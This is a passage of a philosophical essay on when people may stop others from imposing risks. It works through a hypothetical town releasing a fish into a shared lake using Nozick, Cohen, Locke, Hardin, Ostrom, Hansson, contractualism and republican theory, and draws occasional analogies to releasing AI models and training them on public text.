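The acting town might offer to pay for any harm the fish does. Robert Nozick examines this kind of offer in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a state limited to protecting people's rights. He pictures a line around each person, fixed by that person's rights. A boundary crossing is an act that crosses this line without the person's consent. Nozick asks whether such acts should be forbidden, or allowed as long as the person responsible pays full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened.

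Nozick begins with the price of crossing a boundary. Suppose the acting town wants to raise its fish in a private cove. Using the cove is worth 5,000 to the town, and the owner would accept 1,000 or more, so any price in between would suit them both. But if the town takes over the cove and pays full compensation, it pays only 1,000 and keeps the whole 4,000 gain. Nobody has given a good reason why the party that crosses the boundary should get the whole benefit of the exchange. A fairer payment would be the price the two would have agreed on beforehand, which Nozick calls market compensation. The best way to find that price is to let them negotiate.

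Nozick also argues from fear. A man who hears that someone slipped on a path, broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think that person lucky. If a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises him the same sum, he will spend the month jumping at noises. Compensating the victims of such attacks does nothing for the other people who feared being attacked. No single attacker caused that general fear, because it came from living under a system that allows attacks as long as the victims are compensated. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in banning such acts outright. The argument doesn't cover every boundary crossing, since few people would be afraid that somebody might borrow their car and fully compensate them for it.

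He admits that the fear is puzzling, since the victim expects to end up no worse off overall. He explains it by saying that people fear the broken arm itself, rather than the injury and the compensation together. A fishing family might likewise dread losing its way of life even if it trusted the acting town to pay. But he says that if people brought up in a more dangerous society would get used to such threats, fear can't be a very deep explanation of why the acts are wrong.

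Nozick adds that a system that lets people cross others' boundaries if they pay compensation uses people as means, that money can't make up for some injuries, and that the person responsible may not be able to pay. The last objection applies to the acting town, whose households could hardly raise the 18 million that the other nine towns might lose.

Banning every crossing to which the victim has not agreed in advance, as these arguments might suggest, would be too strict, because people would then face punishment for accidents, however careful they had been. The actor may also not know who the victim will be, or may be unable to reach him, or may find that asking would cost more than the act is worth. In such cases Nozick would allow some valuable acts that don't cause fear, provided that the actor compensates the victims afterwards. He excludes cases where the victim refused consent. The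 acting town can't use this excuse, because the nine towns are easy to reach and have refused. A developer whose AI model endangers strangers all over the world has a better claim that it could not have asked them all, but it would still have to be able to compensate them.

### Where a risk becomes a crossing

The argument so far depends on the assumption that releasing the fish crosses a boundary. The acting town can reply that the release probably crosses none, since the fish is unlikely to do any damage. Nozick considers this a serious problem for any theory of natural rights, and he doesn't claim to have solved it.

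One solution would be to forbid any act whose expected harm exceeds some limit. People who believe in natural rights usually think that stealing a penny violates them, which suggests a limit of a penny. But that limit would forbid exposing a household to a 1 in 200,000 chance of losing 2,000, and would probably make most driving illegal. A higher limit looks arbitrary. The release exposes each household to an expected loss of 40, which is 4,000 times the penny limit, but exceeding such a strict limit doesn't prove much.

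Where there is no clear line, Nozick sees three ways to deal with a risky act. Others may ban it, allow it if the actor pays the people it injures, or allow it if the actor pays everyone it puts at risk. Under the second, the acting town would owe the other nine towns nothing if the fish was harmless and 18 million if the fishery collapsed. Under the third, it would owe 40 to each of 9,000 households, or 360,000 in all, whatever happened.

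People can convert one kind of payment into the other. Households that receive 40 each can pool the money to compensate whoever suffers a loss, and households entitled to 2,000 after a collapse can sell that right in advance for up to 40. A pool would work badly at the lake because all the households would lose at the same time, and the 360,000 they collected would cover only a fiftieth of their losses. They would need an outside insurer that covers many unrelated risks.

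The acting town could object that, at a 2% chance of failure, the nine towns gain more on average than they lose, so only the villages downriver lose on average and would need compensation. In his remarks on pollution, Nozick thinks a society should presumably permit a polluting activity if its benefits exceed its costs, and that the fairest arrangement, where feasible, makes the people who benefit pay the people who suffer. For example, if an airport's noise lowers the value of nearby houses, passengers should ultimately bear the cost.

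If there are 1,000 river households, the ten towns can pay them 40,000 out of their combined expected gain of 90,000 and keep the rest. With 2,250 households, nothing would be left. But Nozick limits these remarks to effects on property and expressly excludes damage to things nobody owns, such as a clean and beautiful sky, so they are least useful where a shared resource has no owner.

### The epileptic driver

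An actor who can't pay for the harm it risks presents a further problem. Nozick imagines a driver with epilepsy who might drive all his life without hurting anyone, though nobody can know this in advance. Banning him from driving would seriously disadvantage him in a society that depends on cars, and he would have to pay for taxis or a chauffeur. But if he drives, he may cause harm that he can't pay for. Nozick argues that others may stop him, but that those who become safer must compensate him for the disadvantage.

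He doesn't want this principle to cover every risky activity. Someone who stops another person from playing Russian roulette on him owes that person nothing. Neighbours who prevent a factory owner from using an efficient but very risky process also owe the owner nothing. Driving differs from both because it is an important activity that almost everyone engages in. But almost any conduct can count as normal if it is described broadly enough. Russian roulette can be described as having fun, and using the dangerous process as earning a living.

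Nozick therefore compares the person's position with the normal situation. The driver can no longer do something most people can. A manufacturer who must give up his most profitable process is poorer than he might have been, but he is not at a disadvantage in this sense if he has other profitable processes. If the dangerous process were his only way to earn a living, perhaps he should receive compensation.

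Nozick holds that others may have a right to stop someone only on condition that they compensate him. This is his reply to the objection that they shouldn't need to pay if they have a right to stop him, and should leave him alone if they don't. The payment has to cover the disadvantage he suffers from being stopped, and no more. Nozick would ordinarily leave the price to bargaining, but buying someone's agreement not to endanger you leaves you no better off than if he had never existed. So the driver can't demand whatever his neighbours would be willing to pay for their safety.

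Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, considers these principles highly dubious. He observes that Nozick's argument requires a right to stop not only what is actually dangerous, but also what people believe to be dangerous or do not know to be safe. He also quotes the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, who warned that if people may use force against merely risky activities, "then the sky is the limit".

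This worry is fair in the case of the lake, because the nine towns would be acting on their own estimate, and a nervous enough majority could find a risk in nearly anything. But if the towns had to wait for a rights violation, they could do nothing until the fish had destroyed the fishery. Nozick raises the same difficulty about a person who takes justice into his own hands and may kill an innocent man. He argues that surely some probability short of certainty is high enough to justify stopping him. Rothbard's objection does support making the objectors pay, since objecting would then cost them something.

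### What the nine towns would owe

Under this principle, the nine towns would probably owe the acting town nothing for a simple ban. Stocking lakes with foreign fish is not something almost everyone does. All ten towns have weeds and would still have them after the ban, so the acting town would be no worse off than its neighbours. At a 2% chance of failure, each of its households loses an expected gain of 9, or 9,000 for the whole town, but this loss is not a disadvantage in Nozick's sense.

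Suppose, though, that the weeds have closed the acting town's only harbour, while the other towns can still get their boats out. The ban would then leave its people without the boat access that everyone else on the lake has. If machines could keep the harbour open for 90,000, the nine towns would owe the acting town that amount, or 10 per household, but not a share of what the ban was worth to them.

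Whether they would want to pay depends on how large they think the risk is. If the chance of failure is 3%, the ban saves their households an average of 11.5 each, or 103,500 altogether, so they could pay for the harbour and still be better off. If the harbour cost 120,000, they would do better to allow the release. Nozick considers this the right result, since in his view there should be no ban if safety is worth less to those who gain it than the ban costs those it disadvantages.

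At 2%, the ban costs the nine towns an average of 9 per household before they pay any compensation, so only a cautious town would contribute. The duty to compensate therefore helps distinguish a town that cares a lot about safety from one that merely finds it easy to say no. The test is imperfect because a poor fishing town may care as much as a rich one but be unable to pay.

The river villages would also become safer, so they would have to contribute. If their 2,250 households shared the harbour bill equally with the 9,000 in the nine towns, each household would pay 8. Charging the villagers for escaping a gamble from which they could gain nothing seems harsh, but pedestrians who have never owned a car would be in the same position if they had to help pay for the epileptic driver's taxis.

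The acting town might send the money back and insist on its right to release the fish. Warren reads Nozick as holding that a refused offer still prevents a violation of rights. If this reading is correct, the nine towns must make a genuine offer, but the acting town can't defeat the ban by refusing it. Warren regards this as a further weakness in the argument, and it does fit poorly with a theory that otherwise gives so much weight to consent.

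### Whether a company has autonomy

A town has no life of its own to direct, so its claim to autonomy must come from the people who live there. A company's claim also seems to come from people, though their connection to the company is often looser. Many shareholders hold their shares through pension funds and could not name the companies they partly own.

Companies can make decisions. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a well-organised group can form judgements and pursue goals that differ from those of its members, and that others can hold it responsible for what it does. But they think the interests of individuals should determine which rights it has. Raz's account leads to a similar conclusion. On his account, autonomy matters because making one's own life is part of living well, and a company has no life in that sense.

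The US Supreme Court used a derived view of company rights in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014). A family that owned a chain of craft shops objected on religious grounds to paying for certain contraceptives through its employees' health insurance. The majority allowed the company to bring a religious-freedom claim, reasoning that the law gives corporations rights to protect the people associated with them. The dissenting justices pointed to the thousands of employees who might not share the owners' beliefs. A liberty derived from the owners can conflict with the interests of other people in the same company.

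A liberty that a company derives from its members still has value. If one person may develop and sell a product, a thousand people don't lose that freedom by doing it together, and Ripstein and Nozick would both regard a ban as a restriction on what those people may do with their own property. But if none of them had the right to impose a certain risk alone, forming a company doesn't give them that right.

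When a public authority stops a developer from releasing an AI model, shareholders may lose money, engineers may lose a project they have spent years on, and customers lose a tool they might have used. These losses are real, but for most of the people involved they are a small part of life. Raz's worry that punishment is crude also applies less here, because nobody can imprison a company, though people can lose their livelihoods when a small one is closed.

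A developer that can't release one model but still sells others resembles Nozick's manufacturer, who has lost his best alternative but has other profitable ones. The people restricting the developer would owe it no compensation under Nozick's principle. A lone programmer with one product and no other income would have a stronger claim. Customers who have never had the new model are no worse off than anyone else. But if the authority withdraws a model that some customers already depend on for their work, those customers may have a claim to compensation even if the company has none.

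## When the resource belongs to everyone

The nine towns have mostly had to argue that the fish might damage something, such as their catch or their plans. If they own the lake jointly, they can refuse the fish without showing any damage. But people who say that a lake, the atmosphere or an orbit "belongs to everyone" can mean different arrangements, some of which give an objector far less power than joint ownership does.

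### Three kinds of common holding

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, distinguishes two of these arrangements, common ownership and joint ownership. Under common ownership, nobody strictly speaking owns the land, and anyone may use it on his own initiative as long as he doesn't interfere with similar use by others. Under joint ownership, everybody owns the land together, and they decide collectively what each person may do with it. If two people jointly own a house, one of them can't wall off a third of it against the other's will, even if the part he leaves is worth more than the other's share of the whole house was.

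A third arrangement is a managed commons, in which a defined group holds the resource under rules its members can change. Many village pastures and inshore fisheries work this way. A member may use the resource without asking the others each time, but they can stop him if he breaks a rule, and they can keep outsiders away.

A user of an open lake can therefore object to a net strung from shore to shore, because it stops him from fishing. Unlike a joint owner, he cannot object to a harmless boat just because he dislikes it.

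Joint ownership also comes in stronger and weaker forms. In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka defend the view that people fully own themselves while natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. They say joint ownership requires collective approval, which might mean only a majority. Approval might be needed for every use or only for appropriation, meaning taking part of the resource as one's own. A town that releases fish into the lake takes nothing for itself, so a rule requiring approval only for appropriation might not apply to it, even though the fish could change the lake permanently.

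### Enough, and as good

John Locke, writing in the seventeenth century, believed that God had given the earth to people in common, and he argued that individuals could come to own parts of it through labour. A man who gathers acorns in a wood mixes his work with them and so makes them his, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. Locke denied that the man needed everyone's consent first, since he would starve waiting for it. Someone who takes a long drink from a river likewise wrongs nobody, because the next person still has a whole river to drink from.

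Locke took a different view of English common land. He thought nobody could enclose any part of it without the consent of all the other commoners, because the law had left the land common by agreement. So Locke's view gives the nine towns either a complaint about what is left for them or a veto, depending on how the lake came to be common.

If nobody has made any such agreement, a household that catches fish for its supper meets Locke's condition easily. Releasing the new fish is harder to judge, because it would improve the lake for everyone if it succeeded and leave hardly any fishery for anyone if it failed. Locke's condition doesn't settle how large a chance of leaving too little is acceptable, so the towns would still disagree about 2% and 3%.

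Nozick's version of the condition is easier to meet. It lets a person take an unowned thing if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed in common use. Cohen objects with an example of a world with only two people, A and B, who each get 10 bushels of wheat from the same land. A then takes over the land, organises the work better, pays B 10 bushels and keeps 16. B has lost no wheat, so A meets Nozick's condition. But B might have been just as good an organiser, in which case B could have taken the land, paid A 10 bushels and kept 16. Cohen asks why B should have to accept a rule of first come, first served, especially if B held back out of consideration for A.

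The objection is that Nozick compares A's arrangement with only one alternative, and the town that acts could make the same mistake. Releasing its fish may be better on average than leaving the weeds alone, but if cutting the weeds by machine would bring each household 20 instead of 9, the release leaves each household 11 worse off than it could have been. By acting first, the town would have closed off the better plan for everyone.

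### Able and Infirm

Cohen points out that under joint ownership, B could forbid A to take the land even if B would gain from it. B might have good reason to refuse, because he could then bargain for more than A first offered. The same could happen at the lake even if the fish were perfectly safe. The ten towns would gain 500,000 between them, but any one town could refuse its consent until the other nine handed over most of their 450,000 share.

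Cohen explores this power in a sequel, *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality: Part II* (1986), through two people called Able and Infirm, who jointly own everything except each other. Able can produce food and Infirm can't, but Able may not use the land without Infirm's permission. Cohen assumes that Able can't wait for Infirm to die and inherit everything. He argues that they would share any surplus equally, since neither can live without the other's cooperation, and that Able would get nothing extra for his talent except compensation for work he finds a burden.

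That seems to combine equality with the idea that people own themselves. But people need some part of the physical world for nearly everything they do. If Able must get permission even to stand somewhere, his ownership of himself is a formality. Cohen accepts this and uses it against Nozick. A worker with no property also can't produce anything without an owner's permission, yet Nozick counts him as free. Anyone who thinks Able's freedom is empty should think the same of the worker's.

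Libertarian critics reply that Able could refuse to produce a surplus unless he got more of it. They also say that the comparison fails once there are more than two people, because each additional property owner is another possible employer for the worker, while adding joint owners only increases the number of people who can refuse Able. *Self- and world-ownership* (Weinberg, 1998) defends Cohen, arguing that the critics misunderstand the example's purpose and wrongly think the original ownership of the world matters for settling political disputes.

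Cohen's example may still work as an argument against Nozick despite these objections, but the point about numbers seems right as a warning about shared resources. If each of ten towns had an independent 90% chance of approving a plan, all ten would approve it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If 10,000 households each held a veto, almost every use of the lake, including fishing, would be blocked.

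### Hardin's coercion by agreement

The opposite danger arises when no one has the power to stop anyone else. The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps everything it earns but shares the damage from overgrazing with the others. So each herdsman keeps adding cows, and together they ruin the pasture.

The acting town isn't in this position in the original lake case, because its households face the same odds as everyone else's. But suppose clear water would also reopen the town's harbour, which is worth another 90 to each of its households. At a 5% chance of failure, each of those households expects to gain 33 (0.95 × 140 − 0.05 × 2,000), while each household in the other nine towns expects to lose 52.5. The ten towns together expect to lose 439,500.

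Hardin didn't think appeals to conscience would solve such problems. He observed that a bank robber treats the bank as if it were a commons, and that society forbids robbery rather than urging the robber to be responsible. The ban restrains would-be robbers, but Hardin held that people became freer when they agreed to it. He added that people grumble about taxes but support them to escape the ruin of an unregulated commons. The only coercion he recommended was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected".

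This differs from joint ownership because a majority is enough. If six towns want the fish and four don't, the six may go ahead. It also differs from simply letting the larger side win, because the coercion must be mutual. The nine towns could agree that no town may put a new species in the lake, but it would be hard to call the ban mutual if they stopped this town from releasing fish while keeping the right to do so themselves. Hardin also noticed that ownership nearby can confuse matters, since a factory owner whose land runs to the middle of a stream tends to think he has a natural right to muddy the water flowing past his door. The owner of a pond that floods into the lake could easily think the same way.

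Hardin's formula leaves out who the affected people are and how they would reach an agreement. Many readers concluded that a commons must be either divided into private property or run by a government.

### Ostrom's reply

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who had done neither. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), cites large studies of Nepalese irrigation systems and of forests in many countries as evidence that governments do not always look after a resource better than the people who use it. Laboratory experiments also went against the prediction of ruin. When participants could talk to each other, they took less from the common pool and earned more jointly, although nothing forced them to keep their promises.

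One of her best-known cases is Törbel, a village high in the Swiss canton of Valais, where the anthropologist Robert Netting did the fieldwork. Global Geneva's *Törbel* puts the village's population at 468. Families there own their grain plots and hay meadows privately, but in summer their cows graze together on alpine pastures that belong to the community. In 1483 the villagers signed articles setting up an association to regulate the pastures, forests and waste land. The articles barred outsiders from the common land, even those who bought private land in the village.

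A rule written down in 1517 limits each household to as many cows on the summer pasture as it can feed through the winter. A family whose meadows yield enough hay for four cows may send up four, so it can't buy extra animals in spring and fatten them on grass the other households need. The rule is easy to check, because people can count the cows as they go up the mountain. A local official could fine anyone who sent too many and keep half of the fine, so he had good reason to count carefully. The citizens voted on the rules, elected the people who ran the pasture, and had to do some work on it each year. Netting found no sign that centuries of grazing under these rules had degraded the land.

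Hardin's pasture with no rules was a poor description of pastures like Törbel's. But the villagers did use coercion they had agreed on, as Hardin recommended, so the case supports his remedy more than his pessimism. It undermines the idea that coercion has to come from outside.

Ostrom compared many long-lived commons and identified features they tended to share, several of which bear directly on when users may stop one another. The list in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* begins with clear boundaries around the resource and around the people entitled to use it. Without them, nobody can tell a member who exceeds his share from a stranger who has no share. Another shared feature is that most people affected by the rules can help change them, so a household that loses a vote has still had a say and can try to win the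 next vote.

The monitors check both the resource and its users, and are either users themselves or at least partly accountable to them. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, registered fishermen draw lots each September for named fishing spots and then move along one spot every day, so that each gets a turn at the best. A fisherman who finds someone else's net in his spot can see the violation himself, without an inspector. Kaivanto (2018) cautions that where some spots yield far more than others, such a lottery doesn't enforce itself and needs further arrangements.

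Penalties in these commons are also graduated. A first offender usually pays a small fine, and the penalty rises for repeated or more serious offenses. Ostrom thought this worked because people obey more willingly when they can see that others obey too, and because a small fine reminds an offender of the rule without driving him out of the group.

Graduated penalties seem much less able to deal with the fish. Grass eaten by an extra cow grows back the next year, but a town that releases a breeding species even once does damage to the lake that no later fine can repair. The people managing a commons can still protect it, but they would need to require permission before anyone introduced a new species and set a penalty large enough to deter a first offence. Ostrom described many groups that never agreed on any rules. The groups that did were mostly small, and their members expected to go on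 living beside each other, which is roughly true of ten towns on a lake but not of everyone who uses the same software.

Clear boundaries can also shut out people who have a great deal to lose. In parts of rural Switzerland before the mid-nineteenth century, residents without full rights could make little or no use of the collective woods and pastures. The villages below the lake might be excluded in the same way, with no vote on a gamble that could harm them most.

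### Four verdicts at the lake

In the table, the fish and the lake stay the same, and only how people hold the lake and who objects change. Under joint ownership, all ten towns must agree. In the managed commons, the towns decide on new species by majority vote.

| Who objects | Open to all | Joint ownership | Managed commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One town, to a perfectly safe fish | Release goes ahead | One town can stop it | Release goes ahead |
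| Nine towns, to a 2% risk | They must show that the risk interferes with their own use | Any of the nine can stop it | They stop it by nine votes to one |
| One town, to a 2% risk | It must make the same case as the nine | One town can stop it | Release goes ahead |
| Only the river villages, to a 2% risk | They can make the same case if they use the water | They have no veto | They have no vote |

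The number of objectors matters only in a managed commons, where it decides the outcome. When the lake is open to all, one user's fishing is as good a reason to object as nine thousand users' fishing, and under joint ownership one refusal is enough. The villages have the strongest standing when nobody owns the lake. Under joint ownership or in a managed commons, they would have to rely on the harm principle or some other ground that doesn't depend on ownership.

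If a managed commons has no rule about new species when the acting town announces its plan, the town has broken no rule. The others would have to pass one quickly, and the town could fairly complain if they applied it to a release that had already happened. It would be better for them to ask the town for a short delay while everyone votes.

Even joint owners of the lake have no automatic veto over a pond on the town's own land, because the fish might never reach the lake. Vallentyne and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with people's ownership of their bodies. On the strictest view, you violate someone's rights if, while putting out a dangerous fire, you accidentally send a chip of stone a hundred yards and it lightly flicks their hand. They think most people would reject that view, and they describe a looser form of ownership that may allow exceptions when the probability is very small,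 the harm is trivial or unforeseeable, or the benefit to others is enormous. Losing the fishery would be neither trivial nor unforeseeable, so the pond's owner would have to argue that the probability was small enough.

### Models trained on public writing

Some writers think that AI models already belong partly to the public because of their training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of which people wrote for anyone to read, on sites such as Wikipedia. Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth argue in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) that developers use this shared material without any process for returning value to the people who made it, and that the resulting models may degrade it. Their proposals include having companies contribute good data in return and placing some models under shared ownership. If the public did own part of a model, a developer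 planning to release it could no longer claim to be using only its own property.

The usual reply is that reading a text that belongs to everyone doesn't make the reader's product belong to everyone. A chemist who learned her subject in a public library doesn't owe the library's other readers a say over the medicine she sells. Text is also unlike grass or fish, because reading it doesn't use it up. A developer that only reads therefore meets Locke's condition of leaving "enough, and as good" for others.

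American judges have disagreed about how far the comparison with a human reader goes. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use under copyright law, though keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schoolchildren were learning to write well. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called that a poor analogy, because a single person can use a model to produce countless competing works. Neither case decided whether the public owns anything, because both concerned what individual authors own.

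The reply is weaker if the models discourage people from contributing to the shared resource. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024) that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to it or less use for it. The existing pages remained, but later programmers would find fewer new answers there.

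That is a reasonable ground for asking developers to help maintain what they draw on, but a much weaker one for stopping a particular release, since a model that is useless for finding security holes could draw users away from Stack Overflow just as fast. If all contributors jointly owned the model in Cohen's sense, any Wikipedia editor could block a release that everyone else wanted.

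## Consent, fair exchange of risk and domination

Giving every Wikipedia editor a veto over an AI model would be absurd, but people can object to a risk without claiming to own anything. The simplest complaint against the acting town is that nobody may risk other people's livelihoods without their permission, which the nine towns have already refused to give.

### Why a veto for everyone fails

Doctors work under a rule of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that the rule lets a single patient, who is not an expert, veto some treatments even when many expert physicians disagree. The veto works because an operation mostly affects one body, so a patient who refuses doesn't stop the next patient from accepting.

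The acting town can't release the fish for some households and not for others, so if everyone's consent were required, one refusal would decide the matter for all 10,000, whoever owned the lake. Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that attempts to apply the medical rule of informed consent to engineering, land-use planning and business management have not succeeded. A veto for each exposed person would stop almost every large project. Anything weaker, such as a majority vote, would let projects go ahead but expose some people to risks they hadn't agreed to.

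Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, adds that the vetoes would conflict, since almost everyone who could stop a neighbour from driving does something the neighbour could also stop. Doing nothing can be risky too. A veto over new projects protects the household that fears the fish, but not a neighbour who fears the effects of leaving the weeds alone.

Some philosophers therefore ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, rather than what they have agreed to. Hansson doubts that this helps, because people handle risk by different rules. A town that goes by expected value would accept the fish at a 2% chance of failure, but a cautious town would not. A philosopher could get them to agree by assuming that everyone in the imagined bargain goes by expected value, but then that rule would justify the release without the agreement.

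### Exchanging risks

Hansson proposes starting from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, then asking what can outweigh it. The usual answer in risk analysis is a greater total benefit, but that allows one person to bear the danger while another gets the benefit. Requiring a greater benefit for the exposed person is too strict. It would let Hansson stop all strangers from driving around Stockholm, because they make the city a little more dangerous for him and do nothing for him.

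Drivers can answer that he may drive as well. Each driver accepts a risk from the others in return for the freedom to drive, and all are better off. This covers only people who impose the same risk on each other, but Hansson also wants to cover less direct exchanges. Suppose a factory near your home makes something you never buy, and its emissions slightly endanger your health. A distant factory makes something you do buy and slightly endangers its own neighbours, one of whom buys the product made near you. Chains like this let people exchange risks and benefits without ever meeting.

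He concludes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. He adds that the system must be equitable. Otherwise, the condition would allow a society to give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

The fish alone would cost each household in the river villages 40 on average. But suppose the villages keep a weir that is worth 60 to each of their households and slightly raises the chance of floods around the lake, at an expected cost of 5 to each household there. Together, the fish and the weir would leave each village household 20 better off on average and each lake household 4 better off. Hansson's rule could then allow the release, as long as that division of the gains is fair.

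It is hard to decide what belongs in the system. The villagers may say that the weir has stood for a century and has nothing to do with the fish. The acting town will want to include the weir, and probably the roads and the hospital too. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and says it needs to be made more specific. Even so, it requires the town to give reasons for exposing this particular household, in addition to showing that the release is worth the risk overall.

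### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists make that demand the whole of morality. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it can't be justified to others, meaning that someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* explains the view with one of his examples. A technician named Jones is stuck against live wires in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. Scanlon compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately and finds that no viewer's is nearly as serious, so he concludes that we should rescue Jones however many millions are watching. Some contractualists let numbers count when the individual complaints are almost equally strong, but a viewer's complaint about missing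 ten minutes of football is far weaker than Jones's.

At the lake, each river household loses 40 on average if the town releases the fish, and each lake household forgoes 9 if it doesn't. This method compares the households one against one, which gives the river household the stronger complaint, so a single such household could be enough to stop the release. When the losses were added up, it took 2,250 river households to cancel the ten towns' gain. This differs from the veto because the household's refusal counts only when its complaint is the larger one, and the towns could remove the complaint by paying it 40.

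Those figures describe people's prospects before anyone knows how the release will turn out. Contractualists who compare prospects hold an *ex ante* view, while those who hold an *ex post* view compare the losses people will actually end up with. Both have to decide before the outcome is known, but *ex post* contractualists think that if somebody is going to be badly hurt, it matters little that nobody yet knows who.

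The *ex ante* and *ex post* views lead to different conclusions if the lake case is changed slightly. Suppose the ten towns could clear the weeds with a chemical that spares the fishery and never reaches the river, but each household has an independent 2% chance that the chemical will ruin its well, at a cost of 2,000. Each household has the same prospects as it had with the fish, an expected gain of 9, so nobody has a complaint on the *ex ante* view. Yet it is almost certain that about 200 of the 10,000 households will lose 2,000 each, while leaving the weeds alone would cost nobody more than 50. On the *ex post* view, those 200 could reasonably object.

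Releasing the fish is different because there is a 98% chance that it will hurt nobody. An *ex post* contractualist who accounts for this probability weighs an expected loss of 40 against an expected gain of 49, and has no more reason to object on behalf of the ten towns than an *ex ante* contractualist does. If she ignores the probability, she weighs 2,000 against 50 and must forbid the release even if the chance of harm were one in a million. By the same reasoning, she would have to ban commercial flying, since any plane could crash and hit someone on the ground.

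The *ex ante* view avoids that result. Rethink Priorities credits the philosopher Johann Frick with showing that it can defend mass vaccination, which exposes many people to a tiny risk of serious harm that a few will foreseeably suffer. But the view's verdicts depend heavily on what people don't know. If a cheap test showed which 200 wells the chemical would ruin, their owners could object to a certain loss, but if nobody ran the test, the towns could go ahead and ruin the same wells. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that such views give moral weight to irrelevant information about identity. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger rejects Frick's argument for putting known victims ahead of unknown ones and prefers an amended *ex post* view. Suikkanen's own amendment counts both the harms that occur and the risks people live with.

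In an example from Hansson, the *ex ante* and *ex post* views support different decisions. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will then have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is ten if the gas is vented and 0.9 if the repairman is sent. Hansson thinks a rational manager may still refuse to send him, out of fairness. The *ex ante* view supports that refusal, since no neighbour's risk comes close to the repairman's. The *ex post* view counts against it, since venting will kill around ten people, each of whom loses as much as he would. It would be hard to justify venting to their families afterwards, but also hard to explain to the repairman now why he should go.

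*Ex ante* contractualists also treat the fish and the chemical alike, although only the fish could ruin every household at once. Rethink Priorities accepts what this implies for human extinction. A tiny chance of extinction gives each person only a tiny claim to protection, and contractualists don't add the claims together, so they should generally give to malaria nets before asteroid defence. Anyone who thinks one large disaster is worse than many scattered accidents will probably find this view incomplete.

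### Power to impose risk at will

The acting town might satisfy all of these critics by paying the villages, running its tests and showing every household that the release was a good bet. But it would still have made the decision alone, and it could make the next one alone too.

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if no harm follows. They begin with two cases from the *New York Times*. In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, were throwing rocks at the self-driving cars Google was testing on their streets, and slashing the tyres. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy named O'Polka. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his father's wife complained. In March 2020, janitors in San Francisco found that their contractors had sent them to clean Amazon offices used by people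 with the coronavirus, without telling them. Amazon had informed and protected its technical and finance staff. Ms Carrion, a cleaner in a similar position at Citigroup, asked who guaranteed her safety. Ms Carrion did not catch the virus, and the cars did not injure the O'Polkas.

Maheshwari and Nyholm explain what was wrong using republican political theory, in which freedom means not living at someone else's mercy. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. He still isn't free, because the master could change his mind at any time. Republicans call this domination. Following Philip Pettit, Maheshwari and Nyholm say that power dominates when its holder can use it at will, meaning without needing an independent reason, and with impunity, meaning without facing a serious penalty or a duty to justify himself.

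They think both conditions held in Arizona. Companies had moved their trials there from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules, and no procedure required anyone to consult the residents. Ms Carrion's employers could decide alone whether to protect her, and she could hardly walk away without losing her job. Such dependence matters to the account, because a swimmer who can easily find another coach isn't at his current coach's mercy, even though the coach exposes him to some risk. A difference in power usually makes matters worse, but it isn't essential, since two equally reckless drunk drivers can each take the other's life into their hands.

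This explains how even a small risk can wrong someone. Suppose the fish had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the fishery. Under Feinberg's rules, the nine towns would have a very weak case for stopping the acting town. But if that town may stock the lake with whatever it likes, whenever it likes, the others have to worry about the next fish too. They may put off buying boats or try to stay on good terms with the acting town's mayor. Maheshwari and Nyholm regard this need to please or to keep watch as part of the wrong. They think Oberdiek's account of lost options misses it because he looks at risks people actually impose rather than those they could impose.

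Money doesn't fix this, because people can be fully compensated and remain just as dependent. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving the people at risk a part in the decision and ways to contest it and hold the decision-maker accountable. They would amend Hansson's rule so that a risk is acceptable only if the system or relationship it belongs to involves no domination.

It isn't clear how much this would rule out. Someone who throws a frisbee in a crowded park also puts strangers at slight risk, at his own discretion and without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination gives a reason against such conduct, but that the pleasures of the park can outweigh it. This reply is sensible, but it fits badly with their claim elsewhere that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. For driving, a better answer may be that drivers need licences and can be taken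 to court if they hurt someone, so they don't act with impunity in the first place.

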